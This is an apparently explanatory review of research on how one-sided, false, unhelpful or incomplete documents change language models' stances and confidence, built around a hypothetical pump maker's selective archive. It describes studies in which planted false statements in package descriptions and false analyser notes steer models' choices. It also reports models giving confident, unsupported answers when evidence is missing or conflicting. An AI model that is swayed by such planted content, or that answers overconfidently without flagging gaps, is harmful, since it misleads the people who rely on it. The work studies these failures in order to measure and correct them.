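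The other models varied widely. When the arguments appeared in one paragraph, "yes" answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose from 13% to 60%, while Mistral 7B's rose from zero to 10%. When Cisneros-Velarde also tried stating a claim and asking the models to confirm it with "yes" or "no", instead of asking the question directly, nearly every answer was neutral, with or without arguments. Across all set-ups, most answers that didn't already favour the arguments' side did not change.

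Cisneros-Velarde tested whether a model says "yes" more often after any list of assertions, whatever their topic, by swapping in arguments from other questions. Llama 3.3 70B's "yes" answers fell to about 7%, slightly below their starting rate, so the content of the arguments mattered. He also concludes that sycophancy doesn't explain the effect, but the control is weaker evidence for that because relevant one-sided arguments also hint at what the user believes. Swapping them removes both the hint and the reasons.

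The number of arguments had no consistent effect, perhaps because the range was so narrow. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested up to ten documents, all contradicting the model's original yes-or-no answer. With only one or two documents, it took distinct evidence to reverse an answer. As the number grew, paraphrases of a single document gained influence faster than distinct documents did, whereas a careful reader would give each further paraphrase almost no weight. This result covers only the cases in which the answer eventually changed, so it doesn't show how often answers changed.

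### Persuasion and reading

In these experiments, the models read a few short passages and answered immediately. A model used as a research assistant may read whole books or hold long conversations before answering. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between opposing statements, gave them a long task, and then asked again. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's mind. The reading task used texts by or about political and historical figures, up to 80,000 words long, and in the research task the model searched the web for its own material. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

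| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Deliberate persuasion changed far more answers than reading did, but the questions also differed. The debate and persuasion tasks used moral dilemmas and requests that some models refuse on safety grounds, chosen partly because models disagreed about them. The reading and research tasks used 51 survey questions on political issues such as gun control. GPT-5's answers may therefore have been easier to change in a debate because of the subject as well as the pressure.

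Reading changed the model's answers even when no one was trying to persuade it. Grok 4, which took part only in the reading and research tasks, changed 27.2% of its answers after reading. Longer conservative texts generally changed more answers, while progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all. Research changed fewer answers, probably because the agent collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

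The share of changed answers overstates the net shift, because some changes cancel each other out. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers after reading the texts, but the net shift was about seven points toward conservative positions after conservative texts and about one point toward progressive positions after progressive ones. Most of its initial answers were progressive, which left less room to move in that direction.

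A model's stated answers can also change less than its actions. Geng and colleagues gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a political position. After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated answers but 9.9% of its actions, so a test of stated opinions alone could miss most of the effect.

It is unclear which parts of the texts caused the changes. In a smaller test with three conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers whether it saw the full texts, the texts with the 200 sentences most closely related to each question masked, or only those 200 sentences. Geng and colleagues take the masking result as evidence that the general framing matters more than specific information, but the test doesn't show this, because either part of the text was enough to produce the changes.

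### A change of stance is not a calibration error

Measuring calibration requires outcomes to compare with a model's probabilities. Igoe and colleagues could do this because they used biology hypotheses labeled true or false based on direct scientific evidence. The question of whether it is wise to sell birth control over the counter has no such label, because the answer depends partly on how someone values convenience against medical supervision. For this reason, Triedman and Shmatikov define their issues as matters of opinion and don't treat either a high or a low tendency to change sides as correct.

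A stance score of +0.37 therefore doesn't measure overconfidence, and bringing it back to zero doesn't make a model better calibrated. Llama's 43% is the share of questions it answered with "yes", and the model could have been nearly certain of each answer or close to undecided. The other percentages in these studies aren't confidence levels either.

Changing an answer after reading new evidence can be reasonable, since a model that ignored good evidence would be wrong more often on factual questions. But the shifts show that whoever chooses the documents can influence the answer without including anything false. That influence could cause errors on the factual questions within many policy questions, such as whether over-the-counter sales change the number of unintended pregnancies, which health records could help answer. If one-sided documents moved a model from the right answer to the wrong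 one, staying 90% confident would hurt its calibration much more than dropping to 55%, but the stance score would be the same in both cases.

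## How does retrieved text change a model's confidence?

Some experiments on retrieved text use trivia, science or arithmetic questions with known answers instead of matters of opinion. Researchers change the documents in the prompt and check whether the model's confidence and accuracy change together.

Retrieval can improve calibration and still leave a model badly overconfident. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four small open-weight models four sets of general-knowledge questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. Every model had an average ECE above 0.4 when a search program supplied passages from Wikipedia, and an even higher one without passages. Llama 3.1 8B's average ECE was 0.538 without passages and between 0.409 and 0.472 with them, depending on the search program and the prompt.

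### Unhelpful and false passages

To find out which passages caused the problem, Liu and colleagues combined one passage that contained the right answer with two others of a single type, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Related passages were on the right subject but didn't answer the question. Irrelevant passages were about something else, such as sourdough bread for a question about the Paris climate agreement. False passages supported a specific wrong answer. They also tested each type without the correct passage. The table gives Llama's averages over the four sets of questions, with a range where the order of the passages changed the result.

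| Passages in the prompt | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 0.093 | 0.68 |
| Correct and two related | 0.139–0.145 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Correct and two irrelevant | 0.162–0.164 | 0.53–0.56 |
| Correct and two false | 0.445–0.525 | 0.43–0.60 |
| Related only | 0.258 | 0.69 |
| Irrelevant only | 0.273 | 0.74 |
| False only | 0.777 | 0.42 |

False passages were by far the most harmful. In two of the three passage orders, adding them to the correct passage lowered the AUROC below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. For a question about the home planet of an alien from *The Simpsons*, one passage named the right planet and two named different wrong ones. Llama's response mentioned the conflict but still gave a wrong planet, with a stated confidence of 80%.

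For two of the models and two of the question sets, the researchers also plotted average confidence. It rose when they added related or irrelevant passages to the correct one, and stayed about level when they added false passages. Irrelevant passages should not have raised confidence, since a passage about bread doesn't support an answer about a climate treaty. Confidence should have fallen when two false passages contradicted the correct one. The rise suggests that a company could make a chatbot more confident by adding text to its collection. However, the evidence comes from two small models, and the related and irrelevant passages increased calibration error only modestly compared with the false ones.

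### Training a model to discount bad passages

Liu and colleagues propose three rules. If the retrieved passages include false ones that create a conflict, the model should give the answer and the confidence it would have given with no passages. If some passages are irrelevant, it should ignore them. If no passage helps, it should rely on what it learned in training.

The researchers then trained the models to follow these rules. Each model answered every training question 16 times, first judging whether each passage was useful and whether the passages agreed. A program discarded responses that misjudged the passages or ignored the rules, then kept the remaining response with the lowest Brier score for each question. This left about 2,000 responses per model for fine-tuning.

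Training reduced expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the four models, from 0.405 to 0.296. On prompts with five passages instead of the three used in training, ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.198. The paper reports these reductions as 10.9% and 8.0%, but they are differences in percentage points. Putting the rules in the prompt, without any training, produced about half of the main reduction. Accuracy rose slightly for three models and fell by about five points for Llama.

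The trained models were still poorly calibrated, with average ECEs between 0.264 and 0.344 on the main test. One reason may be how the program chose responses. If a model answers a question correctly once in 16 attempts and states 100% confidence that time, that response has a perfect Brier score. It can then enter the training set and train the model to state full confidence on questions it usually gets wrong.

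### When memory has the same gaps

The rule for conflicting passages treats the model's memory as a safe fallback. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that memory may be out of date and that a contradicting passage may be correct, but they defend the rule as a cautious choice for a model that can't determine which source is right.

But the rule is cautious only if confidence based on memory is reasonably well calibrated, and for these models it wasn't. Llama's ECE of 0.538 without passages was slightly higher than its ECE with one correct passage and two false ones, although the prompts may have differed. A model that followed the rule perfectly would reproduce that error. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from selecting responses with low Brier scores, which required knowing the correct answers.

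The rule also fails if the training text and the retrieved documents share a bias. Suppose a model learned about the medical pump mainly from the maker's archive, so the failure rate it learned is 5.9%. A hospital's search returns the maker's brochure, which gives the same figure, and a regulator's report, which gives the true rate of 20%. Because the documents conflict, the model keeps the 5.9% and ignores the regulator's report, the only source the maker didn't control. Averaging the two documents' figures would have halved the error.

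Falling back on what a model learned in training works better when the training data comes from a broader record than the retrieved documents do. For example, a model trained on recall notices and medical journals should give little weight to a set of brochures that contradicts them. A developer therefore has to know whether the same people selected the training data and the retrieved documents to judge whether this fallback will help.

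If the regulator's report is also missing, there is no conflict to trigger the rule. The rules about unhelpful passages don't apply either, because the brochures are relevant and answer the question.

### When none of the documents helps

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* that unhelpful documents can make models refuse questions they could have answered. They first asked small Qwen and Llama models simple factual questions repeatedly, without documents, to see which questions each model could answer. Then they added documents, usually ten. A search program had ranked the unhelpful ones highly, so they were more like the related passages in the previous experiment than the irrelevant ones.

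Without documents, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 3% of the questions, none of which it could have answered. With ten unhelpful documents, it refused 36% of all questions and 36% of those it could have answered, so its refusals were almost unrelated to its ability to answer. When one of the ten documents was helpful, it refused none and answered 86% correctly.

A model that refuses more often can still be poorly calibrated. When Qwen answered with only unhelpful documents, it was right 17% of the time, down from 41% without documents. Zhou and colleagues found that the models were strongly overconfident in the answers they still gave. With one helpful document, the models tended to be underconfident, except on questions about which they had no prior knowledge.

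The result also depends on how confidence is measured. On English questions, unhelpful documents improved the Brier score from 0.445 to 0.139 for one version of stated confidence, but worsened it from 0.127 to 0.192 when confidence was measured by agreement among answers. Both scores leave out refusals, so part of the change may come from which questions the model answered.

Zhou and colleagues then tried several kinds of fine-tuning on Qwen. Training it to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong without documents made the problem worse. Given only unhelpful documents, it refused 68% of the questions it could have answered. Including unhelpful documents in the training prompts reduced this to 27%. The version with the best Brier score in this test, 0.189 compared with 0.325 before fine-tuning, never refused. A developer who judged calibration by how sensibly the model refuses would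 have picked a different version.

They also built a program that measures the model's uncertainty with and without the documents, and lets it refuse only if it doesn't seem to know the answer either way. With the original Qwen model, this reduced wrongful refusals to 28%, compared with 77% under a simple uncertainty threshold. Like the rule about conflicting passages, the method relies on what the model has memorized. A model that had learned the pump's failure rate from the maker's archive would pass the check because it would be confident even without documents.

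### When half the evidence is missing

A one-sided archive is missing some of the evidence, and *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) includes an experiment that removes part of the evidence directly. The paper tests whether models follow the principles of Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as probabilities. Under these principles, confidence should rise with supporting evidence, fall with opposing evidence and stay the same with irrelevant evidence.

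The study used science, trivia and school mathematics questions, each with a text supporting the right answer, which for mathematics was a worked solution. The texts were altered in several ways, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, were asked to answer and state their confidence. The figures below are simple averages over the two models and three sets of questions.

| Evidence in the prompt | Confidence | Accuracy |
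|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 58% |
| Complete | 96% | 92% |
| About half the sentences removed | 93% | 81% |
| Complete, with contradicting sentences added | 95% | 89% |
| Contradicting sentences only | 86% | 50% |
| Evidence for a different question | 80% | 52% |
| Right answer reached by luck or faulty reasoning | 88% | 85% |

Models were much more accurate with partial evidence than with none. But partial evidence raised their confidence almost as much as complete evidence did, without raising their accuracy nearly as much. The gap was clearest on the mathematics questions. When half the solution was missing, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97% to 77%, but its confidence fell only from 99% to 96%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 95% to 67%, and its confidence from nearly 100% to 96%.

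The effect was much weaker on trivia, where the models already knew most of the answers. Kim and colleagues describe the overall rise in confidence, compared with giving the models no evidence, as marginal. Confidence fell slightly in one of the six combinations of model and question set.

Of these tests, this one is the most similar to an archive with missing reports, but the researchers didn't remove sentences to favour a conclusion, and the remaining text still supported the right answer. The archive misleads because all the missing reports describe failures. If the pump's maker had instead lost 150 of its 1,000 reports at random, about 30 of them would have described failures, and failures would still make up about 20% of the rest. A gap in a worked solution is also easier to see than one in an archive, because a calculation stops making sense when steps are missing.

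Kim and colleagues' contradicting sentences had little effect when the complete evidence was present, whereas false passages badly damaged calibration in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The type of falsehood may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues negated sentences from the original text, which often just denies the right answer. Liu and colleagues' false passages supported a specific wrong answer and outnumbered the correct passage two to one. The two experiments also used different models.

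Kim and colleagues tested models on lucky evidence, such as a text that gives the right answer but says it was a guess. This evidence raised accuracy by 27 points but confidence by only about two. They conclude that models handle unreliable evidence poorly. However, the guesses in their test were always right, so a sensible reader who doubted them would have looked underconfident.

They also varied the apparent quality of the evidence without changing the answer it supported. Models stated higher confidence when the text cited a reputable source than when it cited an anonymous post, but they were no more accurate. A source's prestige barely mattered in Slocum and colleagues' training documents, but it may matter more in a prompt. For example, a company's formal technical report could raise a model's confidence more than the report's contents justify.

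### Predicting whether a document will help

A developer can train a separate program to predict whether a document will lead to a right answer, rather than rely on the model's own confidence. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) described one such program, CalibRAG, in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They had noticed that adding a retrieved document made a Llama model more accurate but also increased its ECE. In Liu and colleagues' test, ECE improved. The results may differ because this Llama model had already been trained specifically to state its confidence.

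The predictor was trained on 20 retrieved documents for each question. One language model wrote advice based on each document, and another, acting as a user, read the advice and answered the question ten times. The share of correct answers was the predictor's training target. If seven of the ten were correct, it learned to give that question and document a probability of about 70%.

In use, the system retrieves 20 documents, picks the one with the highest predicted probability, and reports that probability as its confidence. If that probability is below 50%, the system can rewrite the query and search again.

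On one set of questions, CalibRAG had an ECE of 0.106 and an accuracy of 42%, compared with 0.248 and 39% when GPT-3.5 ranked the documents. The comparison overstates CalibRAG's advantage because Jang and colleagues treated the other system's ranking scores as probabilities, which they aren't intended to be. But CalibRAG also beat methods designed to produce calibrated confidence, including on medical questions it hadn't been trained on. The tests involved no human participants, so they don't show whether the confidence figures would help users.

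Suppose a developer trained such a predictor on questions about whether the pump would work for particular patients. The simulated user would answer "yes" after reading a report of a success and "no" after reading a report of a failure. If the developer took the correct answers from hospital records, "yes" would be right 80% of the time, and the predictor would learn to assign a probability of 80% after a success report. It could therefore correct the overconfidence without any information that reports were missing. If the correct answers came from the maker's archive, the predictor would learn to assign 94% instead.

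Even with hospital records, the system would pass over the failure reports because they lead to the right answer only 20% of the time. Its confidence would be well calibrated, but a doctor who read the chosen document would see only a success and wouldn't get a balanced view of the evidence.

Later work has focused on training the answering model itself. Liu and colleagues fine-tune it on selected responses, and *CalibraRL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to confidence in RAG.

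### How the findings fit together

The experiments conflict less than they appear to, because a model's confidence depends largely on whether something in the prompt seems to answer the question. If something does, models usually become confident, and extra text does little to lower that confidence. If nothing does, they often become less confident or refuse to answer.

| Documents in the prompt | Confidence | Accuracy and calibration |
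|---|---|---|
| Complete, correct evidence | Higher than with no documents (Kim and colleagues) | Accuracy rises more than confidence, so calibration is good |
| Correct evidence and unhelpful text | Higher than with correct evidence alone (Liu and colleagues), but often too low for the accuracy achieved (Zhou and colleagues) | Calibration is somewhat worse than with correct evidence alone |
| Correct and false evidence | About the same as with correct evidence alone | Calibration is much worse in one study (Liu and colleagues) and little changed in another (Kim and colleagues) |
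| Only unhelpful text | Lower (Kim and colleagues), with many more refusals (Zhou and colleagues) | Accuracy falls, and the remaining answers can be strongly overconfident |
| Only false evidence | About the same as with no documents (Kim and colleagues) | Accuracy falls, and calibration is very poor |
| Half of the correct evidence | Almost as high as with all of it (Kim and colleagues) | Accuracy is well below the level with complete evidence |
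| True documents that favour one side | Not tested in these studies | Not tested in these studies |

The pump archive belongs in the last row. Yang and colleagues used one-sided documents like those in the archive, but their questions had no agreed answers to score against. Igoe and colleagues used questions with known answers, but showed models results on both sides. In the table's experiments, the documents that caused problems were false, unhelpful or incomplete, but not selected for the side they supported.

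A collection of genuine success reports would probably raise a model's confidence much as correct evidence does, because the reports are relevant, agree with one another and seem to answer the question. They don't resemble the near misses that made Qwen refuse. The size of the resulting error would depend on how many failures the maker had left out.

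## Do models notice that evidence is missing or selected?

A model could limit that error if it detected a problem with the archive. If the prompt held both the maker's brochure and a regulator's report with a different failure rate, the model could detect the conflict. If a doctor asked how often the pump fails in children and no report mentioned children, it could detect that the answer was missing. The 850 reports alone contain neither clue. The model would have to infer that the true failure rate is probably above 5.9%, because the maker chose the reports and makers have a motive to leave out failures.

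A model may have one of these abilities without the others. Researchers have directly tested whether models notice conflicting or missing evidence, but have only partly tested whether models draw inferences from the motive of whoever supplied the evidence.

### When the evidence conflicts

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models factual claims along with evidence that human annotators had collected. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. The annotators had labelled 150 of the claims as conflicting, including the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. Three models, deciding by majority vote, answered that the evidence refuted the claim, with an average confidence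 of 96%.

The panel gave a one-sided verdict on 28 of the 150 claims (18.7%). Xu tested four newer models individually, and their rates ranged from 21.3% for Mistral Small 4 to 48.0% for gpt-oss-120b, with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 30%. Every prompt contained both sides of the evidence, so a better search program would not have helped.

Xu's prompt also strongly steered the models toward the right answer. It listed when to give a "conflicting" verdict and included an instruction not to reduce mixed evidence to a refutation, along with three worked examples. When Xu replaced all this with the names of the four verdicts and a short explanation of each, the four newer models gave one-sided verdicts on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. Most people who ask a chatbot a question give no such instructions, so these higher figures are probably closer to ordinary use.

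Two of the four models could often find the conflict when asked about it. In a new conversation, Xu showed each model the same claim and evidence and asked only whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 cases where it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. They rarely reported a conflict where the evidence did point one way (8% and 12% of the cases they had judged correctly). The other two models failed a check that Xu had set in advance for whether the question worked, so their results don't count either way. However, the question directs attention to conflict, so a model that finds a conflict when asked may not have registered it while choosing a verdict.

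The panel was almost as confident in its one-sided verdicts about conflicting claims (90% on average) as in its correct verdicts about clear ones (93%). Its ECE on the clear claims was only 0.07, but this good calibration did not extend to mixed evidence. Token probabilities were even less useful for identifying conflicting claims. When Xu read them for gpt-oss-120b, the chosen verdict had a probability of nearly 100% every time, because the model had already stated its conclusion in its written reasoning.

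Xu tried several fixes on the panel. Each roughly halved the one-sided verdicts but also lowered accuracy on claims where the evidence did point one way.

| Rule for the panel | One-sided verdicts on conflicting claims | Accuracy on clear claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| Take a side only if average confidence is at least 90% | 10.7% | 65% |
| Answer "conflicting" if any of the three models does | 10.0% | 67% |
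| Let a separate model veto verdicts on mixed evidence | 10.0% | 65% |
| Combine the veto with a confidence threshold of 85% | 8.7% | 64% |

The third rule helps because voting hides disagreement. In 13 of the 27 one-sided verdicts with a complete set of votes, one model had declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it.

Xu also had each of the newer models list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. This lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims from 29% to 18%, or 17 fewer verdicts, but the model also wrongly labeled 11 more clear claims "conflicting". Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b improved by eight or nine points with little or no increase in false "conflicting" verdicts, and Mistral Small 4 did not improve.

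All these rates depend on the annotators' labels, which may not be reliable. Xu had two people independently review 20 of the claims, and there was no claim that both considered conflicting. Some of the models' errors may therefore be defensible readings of the evidence. That would affect the overall rates more than the finding that models quoted evidence for both sides and still picked one.

### When the evidence is absent

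In Xu's test, the panel of models took a side on six (17%) of the 35 claims that the annotators had labelled as lacking enough evidence.

Models are far worse at noticing missing evidence when the prompt doesn't present its absence as a possible answer. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took questions that a model could answer by analysing a spreadsheet or data file, then altered the files. In 1,205 cases the change made the question unanswerable, for example by removing a necessary column or giving two irreconcilable values for the same fact. The eight models tested could write and run code. A model earned full credit if it declined to answer or asked for clarification and gave the right reason, and half credit if it pointed out the problem but answered anyway.

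The best model, GPT-5.5, earned 24% of the available credit and gave no valid refusal to about two-thirds of the questions. The other seven earned between 6% and 15%. On one of the two question sets, 74.8% of the responses without a valid refusal gave an unsupported answer without mentioning a problem. In some of the others, the model identified that data was missing but continued anyway.

The models were much worse at noticing conflicting information than missing information, earning 0.46% of the credit compared with 16.5%. A program that refers to a missing column stops with an error, whereas one given two columns with the same heading can often use either and continue. Shi and colleagues conclude that models tend to keep following any calculation that runs. This would also explain why these models seldom refused while the small models that Zhou and colleagues tested often did, since a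 damaged spreadsheet still produces a number but unhelpful documents contain nothing that looks like an answer.

The gap between 0.46% here and the much better results in Xu's test is too large for the choice of models to explain. The tasks and instructions also differed. Xu's prompt described conflicting evidence in detail and listed it as a possible verdict, while the data-analysis models had to raise the problem themselves. Shi and colleagues found that warning models about possible defects in the data significantly improved their scores, but they remained low.

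Neither study reports much about how confident the models were when evidence was absent. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Confidence Fails*, using 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. They replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table compares each model's performance before the change and after it, when the replacement option counted as the right answer.

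| Model | Right, original options | Stated confidence | Right, correct option removed | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | over 99% |

A fifth model, Llama 3 8B, chose the "insufficient information" option 15.6% of the time, but the published figures for its errors don't add up. GPT-5 was close to calibrated on the original questions, but after the change its accuracy fell by 64 points and its confidence by only 12. It still gave wrong answers with high confidence less often than GPT-4o, 19% of the time compared with 43%.

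This experiment, though, removed the correct answer from the options without changing the facts of each case. A medical student who knew the right drug and didn't see it on the list would want to answer "none of these". The only alternative to choosing a drug was to say that the information was insufficient, which was untrue. Some models may have avoided that option for this reason and chosen the closest remaining drug. It is also debatable whether a careful reader should have low confidence here, because the student would be sure about the drug and unsure only about which option to choose.

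The researchers also left the options intact and added warnings that clinical details might be missing. The strongest warning lowered GPT-4o's average confidence from 91% to 90% and GPT-4o mini's from 90% to 86%. Accuracy barely changed because nothing was actually missing, so a model could ignore the warning without making more mistakes. Still, the result suggests that a general disclaimer attached to a company's documents would do little to reduce a model's confidence.

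### Reassurance gets less scrutiny

The pump archive contains mostly reassuring evidence, and models may examine such evidence less closely than alarming evidence. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found this pattern in models that check computer code for security flaws. These models often receive notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser to control which notes were true.

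The researchers took functions from real software, both before and after programmers fixed a flaw. For some flawed versions, they replaced true notes with a false note saying that the missing safety check was there. For some repaired versions, they added a false note saying that the check was missing. A model could refute either false note by reading the code in the prompt.

The model deepseek-chat found 64% of the flaws when given false assurances and 75% when given true notes about the same parts of the code. Although false alarms suggested a flaw, the model correctly cleared more of the repaired functions with them (79%) than with true notes (67%), because the alarms led it to look for the check, which it then found. In its written answers, it disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

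Liu and Gao then wrote down their prediction before testing seven more models. They measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts toward its own claim, compared with true notes. False assurances moved verdicts toward "safe" by an average of 11 percentage points, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by about six. The difference between the two shifts averaged 0.16 on a scale from −2 to 2, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.24. One model, Kimi K2.6, didn't show the pattern and called nearly every function vulnerable regardless of the notes.

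Models are misled mostly because they don't check the notes. When the researchers asked deepseek-chat to verify each note separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. They then built a remedy in which one call to the model verifies the notes and a second call judges the code, with the refuted notes marked as contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the share of flaws that deepseek-chat detected despite false assurances from 54% to 66%. Another model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

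Changing the instructions was less reliable. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points in the first set of functions but by only 7 points in a new set, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Printing the line of code that a false note cited had no effect, even though the line contradicted the note.

The remedy works because the code is available to check. If the pump's maker says the pump has a low-battery alarm, a model with the design documents can look for it. But if the maker says the pump is reliable and supplies 800 true reports of successes, every report will pass verification. A second call can't find the 150 omitted reports because they aren't in the prompt.

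The analyser in these experiments also had no stake in whether the code was safe, and the notes were false rather than selected. The experiments didn't measure calibration, so the 11-point shift is a change in the direction of the models' verdicts. But if models scrutinise reassuring claims less, whatever the source, a company that wants to reassure readers has an advantage.

### Naming the source of a claim

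A simple remedy would be to tell the model who supplied each document. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested this with a model that chose between two software packages. Each package's publisher had written its description, and one description contained a false statement about the competitor. In all 72 cases without any label, the model chose the package whose description contained the false statement.

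The researchers then rewrote each description as a quotation attributed to its publisher. The model still chose that package in all 72 cases. Its replies often named the publisher as the source and then treated the statement as fact. When the researchers added a warning that publishers had written the descriptions and that nobody had checked their claims about other packages, the model chose that package in 51 of 72 cases. The warning also changed 9.3% of the model's choices between ordinary packages, where no one had planted a false statement.

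A careful buyer would have given the statement little weight, because a publisher gains from disparaging a rival. The model had the information needed to infer this but did not use it. The result comes from one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was initially misled by the statement every time. An undecided model might respond more to a name. The test also required the model only to recognise that an interested party might say something false. To correct for a one-sided archive, a model would have to infer that an interested party who said nothing false had left something out, and then estimate how much.

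The publisher's name alone had little effect here, just as famous sources had little effect in Slocum and colleagues' training documents. A label naming a well-respected manufacturer might even raise models' confidence instead of lowering it, since citing a reputable source in Kim and colleagues' prompts made models more confident.

### How many observations a belief is worth

A reader who doesn't discount a source may still give it too much or too little weight. One way to measure that weight is to present new evidence and see how far the belief moves. For a belief about a proportion, such as a failure rate, the usual formula is

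observations the belief is worth = new observations × (share in new observations − updated belief) ÷ (updated belief − original belief)

Suppose a reader of the pump archive believes that 5.9% of uses fail, then learns that a hospital recorded 10 failures in 50 further uses, or 20%. If the reader's estimate rises to 10%, the original belief carried as much weight as about 122 observations (50 × 0.10 ÷ 0.041). If the reader had given all 850 reports full weight, the estimate would have risen only to 6.7%.

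A reader who gives 850 reports the weight of only 122 will change their beliefs too much in response to new evidence, much as models overreacted to individual results in biology. Giving the reports too much weight has the opposite effect.

A model cannot work out the right weight for a summary without counts. If the pump's maker writes that its product "has an excellent record in hospitals", the sentence might rest on 20 uses or 20,000, and the weight the model gives it may have little to do with the evidence behind it. The maker also chooses the wording. An independent summary without counts could also be given too little weight.

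Requiring counts would solve that problem but would not undo the selection. A summary that reports 50 failures in 850 cases describes the archive accurately, but a model that gave it the full weight of 850 cases would be harder to correct afterwards. The hospital's 50 uses would move its estimate by less than one percentage point. A model that treated the 850 reports as only 122 would reach 10% after the same 50 uses, which is still too low but closer to the true 20%. Underweighting the evidence therefore gives partial protection when the sample is selected, although it is an error when the sample is fair.

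### A possible common cause

Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) offer a single explanation for several failures of this kind in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*. In the psychology of judgment, metacognitive myopia describes people who use the information in front of them competently but don't ask how it got there, as when Enke's participants averaged the numbers on the screen and forgot the hidden ones. Scholten and colleagues propose that language models lack both monitoring (checking whether information is valid) and control (changing how they use information after finding a problem with it). They expect such a model to use invalid information, be swayed by repetition and neglect base rates, among other errors.

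The experiments described here were not designed to test this hypothesis, but several results fit it well. The code auditors could refute most false assurances but often didn't check them, which looks like a lack of monitoring. GPT-5.6 Terra could quote evidence for both sides of claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and the software-choosing model named the publisher and then relied on the publisher's statement. Both results look more like a lack of control. The hypothesis also fits the earlier finding that paraphrases of one document gained influence faster than distinct documents did.

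Other results fit the hypothesis less easily. A model that didn't monitor its evidence should accept false alarms as readily as false assurances, but most of the auditors disputed the alarms far more often. Liu and Gao suggest that models search for something when told it is missing, but stop searching when told it is present. This explanation concerns where a model directs its attention, which a general lack of monitoring doesn't predict. The effect of instructions also fits poorly with the strongest version of the hypothesis. Detailed guidance cut Mistral Small 4's one-sided verdicts from 59% to 21%, so at least that model had some ability to act on a conflict.

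Training incentives could produce some of the same behaviour. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, and Xu points out that such scoring would discourage both "conflicting" and "not enough evidence" as answers. This explains why a model that sees a gap in the evidence would answer anyway, but not why a model would fail to look for the gap.

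## How can calibration be measured and corrected when the evidence is skewed?

Models seldom recognize on their own that a record is one-sided, so testers have to measure the resulting error. They need questions whose answers are known from actual outcomes, recorded by a source that the record's owner doesn't control. For example, if a model's evidence about a medical pump comes from the manufacturer's reports, testers could compare its forecasts with a hospital's own log of whether each pump worked. Held-out reports from the manufacturer wouldn't reveal the error, because a misled model looks perfectly calibrated on them.

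Labels can also depend on the record indirectly. If a tester asks doctors to judge from the maker's reports whether the pump is safe, the failures missing from those reports will skew their verdicts too, however careful the doctors are.

Outside outcomes are rarely complete, but they can still be used to calculate a model's minimum error. Suppose a hospital tries to follow 100 uses of the pump and loses track of 20. The pump worked in 68 of the other 80. Its true success rate is then between 68%, if it failed in all the missing cases, and 88%, if it worked in all of them. A model that gave a 94% chance of success each time was overconfident by at least 6 percentage points.

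### Same questions, different documents

A tester can separate the effect of the documents from the difficulty of the questions by asking each question in four separate conversations: with no documents, with balanced documents, with documents favouring a claim, and with documents opposing it. The three sets of documents should be similar in length. For the pump, the balanced documents should be a random sample of the hospital's log, in which about one report in five describes a failure, rather than an equal number of successes and failures.

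The first figure to report for each condition is the signed error:

signed error = mean confidence in the claim − share of claims that are true

Confidence here always means the model's confidence that the claim is true, such as "this pump will work", even if the model answers that the pump won't. A positive signed error means that the model's confidence in such claims is too high on average. The tester should also report the expected calibration error (ECE) in each condition and the shift in mean confidence between conditions.

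The figures below are invented. They describe 200 claims, of which 100 are weak (20% are true) and 100 are strong (80% are true).

| Documents | Confidence in weak claims | Confidence in strong claims | Signed error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 0 points | 0.20 |
| Balanced | 30% | 70% | 0 points | 0.10 |
| Favouring the claims | 50% | 80% | +15 points | 0.15 |
| Opposing the claims | 20% | 50% | −15 points | 0.15 |

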